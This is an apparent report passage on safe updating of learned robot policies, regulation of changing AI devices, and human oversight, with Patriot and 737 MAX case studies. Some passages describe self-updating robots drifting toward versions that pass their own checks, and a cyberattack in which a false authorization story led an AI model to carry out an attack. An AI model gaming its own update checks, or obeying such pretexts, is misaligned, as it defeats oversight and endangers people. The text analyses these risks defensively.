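The new policy is dangerous almost three times as often, and a quarter of its dangerous runs no longer trigger an alarm. A manager who looks only at the number of alarms would see no change. The detector may need recalibrating, because a new policy puts the robot in different situations and a new encoder changes the detector's inputs. But engineers need runs of the updated robot with known outcomes to do this, and they should set the threshold based on how many dangerous runs the detector misses.

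Removing a filter after training can also be unsafe, even if the policy has a spotless record, because the filter may have been correcting its mistakes. If the policy proposes an unsafe command in 3% of cycles and the filter catches them all, the motors never receive one. Without the filter, at 50 hertz, they would receive an average of 1.5 unsafe commands a second. Training may have taught the policy to stay within some limits, but as Zhou and colleagues point out, the filter no longer directly enforces them once it is removed. They recommend logging the proposed and executed commands separately, so that frequent corrections can't hide an unsafe policy.

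The same problem affects robots that choose their own updates. If the training data leave out the occasions when a person or a filter stepped in, assisted successes look like evidence that the policy is safe on its own. A robot's procedure for accepting updates can also drift toward versions that pass its own checks but are physically riskier. Zhou and colleagues therefore want the safety requirements and an independent evaluation to stay outside the robot's control. If an AI agent reads logs or edits code as part of the process, no text in those logs should count as permission to change the requirements or disable the stop.

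No robot in the surveyed systems has yet been shown to improve its own method of improving, so there is little evidence about safety over many such updates. If each update has at most a 0.1% chance of causing a physical violation, the chance of at least one violation is at most 1.2% over twelve monthly updates and at most 5.2% over 52 weekly updates. These totals are valid only if the 0.1% limit still holds for each update after all the earlier changes.

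### Rules for medical devices

Regulators in several fields already approve some changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies to medical devices that use AI, which can include surgical robots. A manufacturer submits the plan along with the device. If the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. FDA slides list the plan's three parts: a description of the modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

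Such a plan is an envelope for updates. For a robot that removes kidney tumors, it might permit the manufacturer to retrain the tumor-finding network on more scans if the network's error on a fixed set of new cases stays below 2 millimeters. Reducing the margin of healthy tissue that the robot removes around a tumor would be outside the plan. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), a change that falls outside the plan or fails its criteria needs a new submission. The plan can cover automatic updates and updates to only some devices, so two hospitals may have different versions of the same robot.

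The FDA first finalized this nonbinding guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports that the agency had added a section on tracking versions. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a planned final guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general.

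European medical device law is less flexible about changes to a learned policy. Gumbs and colleagues argue that it is designed for devices that stay the same after certification, while a learning system may retrain itself or get worse unnoticed. They favor continuous monitoring, with automatic suspension when the system crosses certain thresholds.

### Rules for machinery

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will cover most factory robots in Europe. It applies from January 20, 2027, according to CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, and the older Machinery Directive remains in force until then. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. A change is substantial only if it meets all of these tests:

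- Somebody makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine is on the market or in use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

A factory that installs another company's policy on the sorting arm hasn't made a substantial change if the existing scanner and speed limits still give enough protection. The change probably is substantial if the factory also raises the speed and has to reprogram the safety controller for a larger scanner zone. The definition is therefore consistent with relying on the filter for safety. It also gives manufacturers an incentive to describe future updates broadly, because a change they planned can't count as substantial.

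The regulation treats learned safeguards more strictly than learned policies. According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must assess safety components whose behavior is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning. This clearly includes a person detector that keeps learning in the factory, but it is less obvious whether it includes one that engineers train once and then freeze. A learned policy that works behind a conventional filter is not itself a safety component.

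*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how these rules fit with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Machinery used to be directly subject to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Since July 27, 2026, only a few of the Act's provisions have applied to it. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2, 2028.

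Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI increasingly performs the safety functions of mechanical guards, so a failure can injure or kill someone. The Omnibus requires a consistent level of protection, but the Commission still has to write the details. The high-risk rules for products still directly under the AI Act, such as medical devices, start on the same date in 2028, so the move does not cause the wait.

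For those products, the Omnibus also gives manufacturers a reason not to update. A high-risk system already on the market before August 2, 2028 is generally exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly. The manufacturer of a surgical robot could therefore postpone those duties by keeping an old policy, even if a newer one would be safer. The explanatory text doesn't settle whether retraining a network counts as a significant change.

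### Rules for vehicles

Cars receive software updates overnight, so regulators need to know what software each car is running. *UN Regulation No 156*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), entered into force on January 22, 2021. It applies to cars, trucks, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates.

A manufacturer needs an audited system for managing updates before it can get a vehicle type approved. According to *UNECE R156*, by the software company itemis, the company must always have proof of what software each of its vehicle types is using and of whether a given update has consequences for the type's approval. Each vehicle can carry identification numbers for the software that matters to its approvals. *Software Update Management Systems*, by the testing company UL, gives the example of a number for the steering software, which an inspector can read from the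 car.

The UN's vehicle forum adopted a new series of amendments to the regulation in November 2025 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R156*, 2025). GlobalAutoRegs also records 2026 proposals that would let manufacturers apply for separate approvals for the software in new cars and in cars already on the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) describes another document, which gives optional guidance on assessing how an update affects compliance, protecting wireless updates and notifying the vehicle's user.

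| Rule | What a manufacturer can settle in advance | What leads to a new approval or assessment |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Specific changes and the tests they must pass | A change outside the plan, or one that fails its tests |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Changes the manufacturer foresees or plans | An unplanned change that adds risk and requires certain new protections |
| UN Regulation 156 | The process for assessing and tracking updates | An update that affects an existing approval |

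The FDA's approach is the most useful model for a learned policy because it ties each permitted change to a test. Regulation 156 is better for tracking a large fleet, but a perfect record of versions doesn't show that the latest one drives safely. In all three cases, the manufacturer or owner is usually the first to judge whether a change needs outside review.

### An update from start to finish

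Suppose the sorting arm's owner has 20 identical arms and wants to install a policy that picks up brackets faster. The envelope stays the same.

1. Record the versions. The owner writes down the current and proposed versions of the policy, encoder, filter, thresholds, scanner and gripper, along with the envelope they belong to. The factory standard's checksum would reveal a changed safety setting, but the policy needs its own identifier. Zhou and colleagues also want the record to link each version to the conditions, interventions and outcomes behind its safety assessment.

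2. Repeat the old tests. Engineers run the new policy on every situation the old one handled, and on past failures. They measure its computing time and check that it uses the same units and coordinates as the filter. They also unplug the scanner to confirm that the arm still stops. Passing the old tasks isn't enough, since Zhou and colleagues cite simulations in which a policy that forgot less about its tasks did not reliably stay as safe.

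3. Keep some tests secret. If an unsafe policy has a 5% chance of passing the tests by luck, and a team tries 20 unsafe versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. This is the counterexample again, with whole policies in place of single commands. The final test should therefore use situations that nobody used to choose or improve the policy.

4. Run a silent trial. The new policy receives live sensor readings and proposes commands, but the old policy moves the arm. A copy of the filter counts how many of the new policy's commands it would have changed. Suppose it would have changed 0.6%, compared with 0.4% for the old policy. In an eight-hour shift at 50 hertz, that is 8,640 commands instead of 5,760. The engineers should find out where the extra ones occur before going further. The trial can't show where the new policy's own movements would have led, because the old policy determines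 what happens next.

5. Release it to one arm. The first shifts take place at reduced speed with the walkway closed. If the results are good, the owner restores normal conditions and then adds more arms. Zhou and colleagues distinguish accepting an update, which makes it the basis for later versions, from releasing it to operate under stated conditions. A policy can pass every software test and still have permission to run on only one arm.

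6. Watch the intervention rate. Before the release, the owner sets an expected range, such as 0.5% to 0.7% per shift, and keeps the filter's thresholds fixed. A higher rate suggests that the policy is pushing against its limits more often. A much lower rate may be good news, or it may mean that the scanner has stopped detecting people. The owner also counts sorted brackets, near misses and stops, because the intervention rate covers none of these.

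7. Roll back if necessary. If the rate leaves its range, the arm finishes its fallback, and the owner restores the old policy together with the encoder and settings that belong to it. The switch should happen while the arm is at rest with an empty gripper, so that the old policy doesn't inherit a half-finished movement. Restoring a policy can't repair worn brakes or reverse a change in friction, as Zhou and colleagues point out. If the rate stays high after the rollback, the cause is probably somewhere other than the new policy.

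Starting with one arm limits the harm but reveals rare faults slowly. If a fault appears on average once in 100 shifts, one arm has about a 10% chance of showing it in ten shifts, while 20 arms have about an 87% chance over the same period. The owner therefore has to keep monitoring and keep the old version ready after all 20 arms have the new policy.

### Evidence for a wider envelope

After a successful update, the owner may want to raise the arm's speed limit from 0.5 to 0.7 meters per second. Months of safe work at the old limit provide little evidence about the new one, because the arm never had to stop from the higher speed. The calculation below uses the arm's earlier delay of 0.1 seconds and braking rate of 2 meters per second squared. It also assumes that a visitor walks at 1.6 meters per second and allows 30 centimeters for the scanner's limitations and position errors.

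| | At 0.5 m/s | At 0.7 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Margin inside the edge of the cell | 13 cm | 21 cm |
| Distance at which the arm must start to respond to a visitor | 97 cm | 121 cm |
| Energy in a collision, compared with now | 1 | 1.96 |

Increasing the speed by 40% nearly doubles the energy of a collision. The owner needs braking tests from 0.7 meters per second with the heaviest bracket, a check that the scanner detects visitors at least 121 centimeters away, and new contact measurements if people can reach the arm. If the walkway is only a meter from the arm, the higher speed is unacceptable no matter how good the policy is. Someone with the authority to approve the original envelope must approve the new one.

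Narrowing an envelope usually needs less evidence, and an owner should be able to do it immediately after an accident. But a tighter limit can create a problem if the forbidden area now includes the arm's resting position, or if the fallback has to cross that area to reach safety. The owner should stop the arm, apply the tighter limit and test the fallback before restarting work.

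## Does approval in advance keep people in charge?

The manager who signs the sorting arm's envelope in January is responsible for what the arm does in June, although she doesn't approve its movements individually. People disagree about whether signing the envelope also puts her in charge of the arm.

### A veto or a rule

Supporters of approval in advance argue that a supervisor with a stop button usually can't press it in time to stop a fast robot. Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of autonomous systems, makes this argument about weapons in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. When a weapon acts before anyone can intervene, he writes, "The commander owns the consequence but never owned the decision." With approval in advance, a filter enforces a speed limit in every control cycle, including those nobody watches. The manager can also take a week to choose the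 limit, with help from engineers and braking tests.

Devitt describes this as command, in which a person is responsible for how a system operates but doesn't constantly steer it. She adds that very slow machines raise a similar problem. Nobody can stay attentive to an underwater vehicle that crosses deep ocean at a few knots, so she suggests simulating its decisions at a faster speed so that people can judge them beforehand.

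Critics reply that the manager is approving situations she can't foresee. Devitt's conditions for moral responsibility include being able to foresee the consequences of a decision, and nobody can foresee every movement of a learned policy. This objection is weaker for physical bounds. The manager doesn't have to predict how the arm will reach for a bracket if she knows that it can't leave its cell and will stop before anyone who enters can touch it. The objection is much stronger when a limit depends on recognizing objects, because she would have to foresee the robot's mistakes.

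Approval can also become routine. A manager who has signed fifty envelopes without an accident has little reason to read the next one closely. Supervisors of the kidney robot rejected about one plan in five, but its errors were frequent and often visible on the screen. An approver who rarely sees a flawed envelope doesn't get that practice at catching errors. An owner could test for this by occasionally submitting an envelope with a deliberate mistake, such as a stopping distance measured with an empty gripper, and recording whether the approver notices.

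### The moral crumple zone

Another worry is that the wrong person will take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is held responsible for an accident despite having had little control over the automated system involved. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the nearest operator takes the blame and the technology is protected.

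One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early news coverage blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that blaming them leaves out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had ignored recurring problems with the filters.

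She also discusses the Uber crash in Tempe, after which the safety driver faced possible manslaughter charges. That case only partly fits the idea, because an attentive driver would probably have had time to act.

Approval in advance can shift blame from a robot's operator to the person who approved its actions, even if that person had no control over them. Suppose the manager responsible for a robot arm signs a form that the integrator wrote, but she has no way to check the braking figures and no power to delay the line. The company can then blame her if something goes wrong, because she signed the form.

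### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", a term from the debate about autonomous weapons. Neither condition requires a person to act at the same moment as the machine.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the facts that matter for those reasons. One can test this by changing those facts and checking whether the system's behavior changes accordingly. For example, an image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but relied on snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

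The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Drunk drivers are responsible for crashes they were too drunk to prevent, because they chose to drink knowing that they would drive. Responsibility for a robot's movement can trace back to an earlier decision in the same way.

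The sorting arm's envelope exists to keep people from getting hurt. The arm tracks that reason when a visitor walks into the cell, because the scanner detects them and the arm brakes. It fails to track it if the visitor crawls in below the scanner's beam, because the arm keeps moving. It also fails if it has trapped somebody's hand, because the envelope makes it hold still when it should let go. The owner could prevent the first failure with a fence, since changing the surroundings can improve tracking just as changing the robot can. Preventing the second requires a fallback other than holding still.

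The tracing condition is not met if knowledge and responsibility belong to different people. For example, the integrator's engineer may know that the scanner misses people near the floor but assume that the manager will keep people out, while the manager may know that she is answerable but believe that the scanner detects everyone.

A system can meet both conditions and still do harm. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it and is therefore to blame.

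### Enforcing permission outside the model

Oktenli wants to build the machine so that it can act only with the commander's authority. He cites a cyberattack, disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers used a false story about an authorized defensive exercise to get an AI model to carry out most of an attack on about thirty organizations. An adversary who can mislead a model may also get past the safeguards inside it. Oktenli would therefore put the permission check outside the model and anchor it in hardware that the model doesn't control.

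He adds a rule that before a high-stakes action, the system must wait a limited time for authorization and abort if none arrives. A second rule makes the authority it needs depend on the target. The system might reposition itself freely, but it would need a person's explicit consent to strike near protected civilian infrastructure.

The case for an independent check is strong, and safety filters for robots follow the same principle. The waiting rule is harder to apply to robots, because a humanoid in mid-stride can't simply do nothing. Oktenli also warns that a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm. Matching authority to the target doesn't prevent this by itself, so the check would also need to limit accumulated actions.

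A more basic reply is that even perfect enforcement can't repair a badly chosen rule.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The US Army had authorized fast, highly automated engagement because ballistic missiles leave too little time for manual control.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on March 22. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The aircraft didn't answer the battery's identification signal, probably because its transponder had lost power. The track met all the criteria for a missile, so the crew fired.

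*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the crew that shot down the jet had followed the rules and that US Central Command found no negligence. The British board of inquiry counted the rules among the causes. Their criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

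The crew had about a minute to decide, more than 20 times the average takeover time in the driving studies, so slow reactions weren't the problem. But they had little information beyond the computer's classification. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

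Commanders then tried to add a second check by leaving the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that it couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready, as the Army psychologist Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017). On April 2, radar interference produced a false missile track. The tactical director ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order led to a launch, and a missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

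The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary of its investigation, which differs on this point. According to the summary, two batteries and a command center reinforced each other's mistaken identification, and the center ordered the launch. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, which Hawley considers unwarranted. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

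The automation also did the job the Army wanted it for. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, succeeding against eight and probably the ninth. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same period. Mistaking one sortie in about 4,600 for a missile would have given Patriot as many false targets as real ones. The Board concluded that the largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war.

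*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had already revealed problems with misclassified targets, but this information never reached the operators' training. Tracing failed as it did for the imaginary engineer and manager, because the testers who knew the limits were not the commanders who had the authority.

The shootdowns are strong evidence that a rule shouldn't be trusted merely because people approved it and the crew followed it. They are weaker evidence against approving rules in advance, because narrower criteria might have saved the Tornado without requiring anyone to react faster.

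### Hidden authority on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Patriot crews knew that their system could fire automatically, but pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX were largely unaware of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without their command. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS before the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

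MCAS had something like an action envelope. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that it acted only in manual flight, with the wing flaps retracted, when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. Pilots could counter the movement with a switch, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. On the Lion Air flight, it did this more than 20 times because it relied on a single sensor that was faulty. A limit on repeated activations would have helped, as would a comparison with the sensor on the other side, which read about 20 degrees lower.

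Boeing expected pilots to step in if MCAS malfunctioned. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that Boeing had concealed MCAS from pilots, and that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing didn't share this with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft.

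The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that, according to Indonesia's investigators, Boeing assumed pilots would respond in three seconds and never considered repeated activations in its simulator tests. According to the NTSB, the tests also left out the sensor fault and the other alarms it would set off. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reports that the investigators told victims' families that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. Approval under accepted guidelines therefore did little to put anyone in charge.

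An update made the problem worse. AirInsight, quoting the House investigation, reports that Boeing expanded MCAS to low speeds in 2016. Within hours of getting the redesign approved, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the crew manual, and the FAA agreed.

### What real authority requires

These failures suggest six conditions for an approver to have real authority over a robot.

To understand what they are approving, the approver needs to see the worst test results as well as the averages. For the sorting arm, these include the longest stopping distance and every time the scanner missed a person. Evidence like Boeing's 10-second result should reach whoever approves a system and whoever has to act as its fallback.

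A person asked to approve an envelope needs the power to refuse. Some Boeing employees act on the FAA's behalf when they check the company's designs. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", according to the House committee's staff. A manager who will lose her bonus if the line starts late is in a similar position, so someone outside production should be able to support her if she refuses.

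The permission should expire on a set date, or earlier if its assumptions change. The Patriot crews needed someone to check the classification criteria against the aircraft and missiles they would actually meet in Iraq, so a new expiry date alone wouldn't have helped them.

People must know how to revoke the permission, and they must be able to control the machine once they have. Flight data suggest that the Ethiopian crew used the switches that cut power to the stabilizer, the part of the tail that MCAS moved. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and the pilots had to keep pulling back on the controls to stay level. They appear to have restored power about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

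**Records of interventions.** The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault the day before it crashed. A third pilot in the cockpit told the crew to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely. Afterwards the captain reported several warnings but not that the crew had used the switches, so the next crew didn't learn what had worked.

Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriot nearly hit friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, but the Army came out of that war more confident in the automatic mode. After a serious near miss, the permission should be suspended until someone has explained what happened.

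### The oversight duty in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and can include measures the provider builds in. Article 14 therefore doesn't require a person to approve every movement of a robot.

| Condition | How Article 14 compares |
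|---|---|
| Understanding | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware that people tend to trust automation too much |
| Power to refuse | Overseers must be able to decide against using the system, or to override it |
| Expiry | No equivalent |
| Revocation | Overseers must be able to stop the system in a safe state |
| Records of interventions | Other articles require logs, though not specifically of every intervention |
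| Review after near misses | Other articles require monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents |

Article 14 mainly concerns the people who oversee a system in use, while the six conditions also cover whoever sets its bounds beforehand. The article gives no measure of whether an overseer can act in time and sets no maximum response time, though one could argue that oversight isn't effective if the overseer always presses the stop button too late.

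The duty in Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to regulated products such as medical devices. The Machinery Regulation will set an equivalent duty for factory robots. The Act excludes military systems, so Article 14 wouldn't cover a Patriot battery.

### Slowing the robot down

An owner who doesn't trust approval in advance could slow the robot until a person can review what it does. Suppose a worker's hand is 20 centimeters from the sorting arm's gripper, and a supervisor needs the average 2.72 seconds to press the stop button. With a brake delay of 0.1 seconds and braking of 2 meters per second squared, the fastest safe speed v satisfies

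v·(2.72 + 0.1) + v²/4 = 0.2

which gives about 7 centimeters per second, a seventh of the arm's limit. Moving one meter would take 14 seconds instead of 2. If the supervisor needs 10 seconds, the speed falls to 2 centimeters per second, and the same movement takes 50 seconds.

Slowing the arm doesn't keep the supervisor attentive. Hawley quotes an Army general who described Patriot duty as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A supervisor who watches an arm move slowly back and forth all day may miss the one movement that matters.

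Oktenli rejects slowing weapons to human speed because an enemy won't slow down. Patriot's later history gives him some support. After the second shootdown, the Air Force required specific authorization for every engagement, even in self-defense. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrives. No more missiles came, so nobody learned what damage the delay would have allowed. A factory, however, has no enemy, and its owner can choose to slow the robots and accept lower output.

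Slowing a robot down is practical when it can safely hold still and the work can wait, as in inspecting an empty tank, moving a fragile object or trying out a new policy. It is impractical when gravity or other people determine how fast the robot must act. A humanoid that loses its balance falls just as fast even if it was walking slowly, and a car crawling along a highway endangers the traffic behind it.

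Owners can often get most of the benefit of human review by having the robot pause only for unusual cases. If a robot arm handles 1,000 brackets in an eight-hour shift and each review takes 30 seconds, reviewing every bracket would take more than eight hours. Reviewing only the ten that the arm can't identify would take five minutes. But somebody has to decide beforehand which cases make the arm pause, and the arm won't pause for a bracket that its policy confidently misidentifies.
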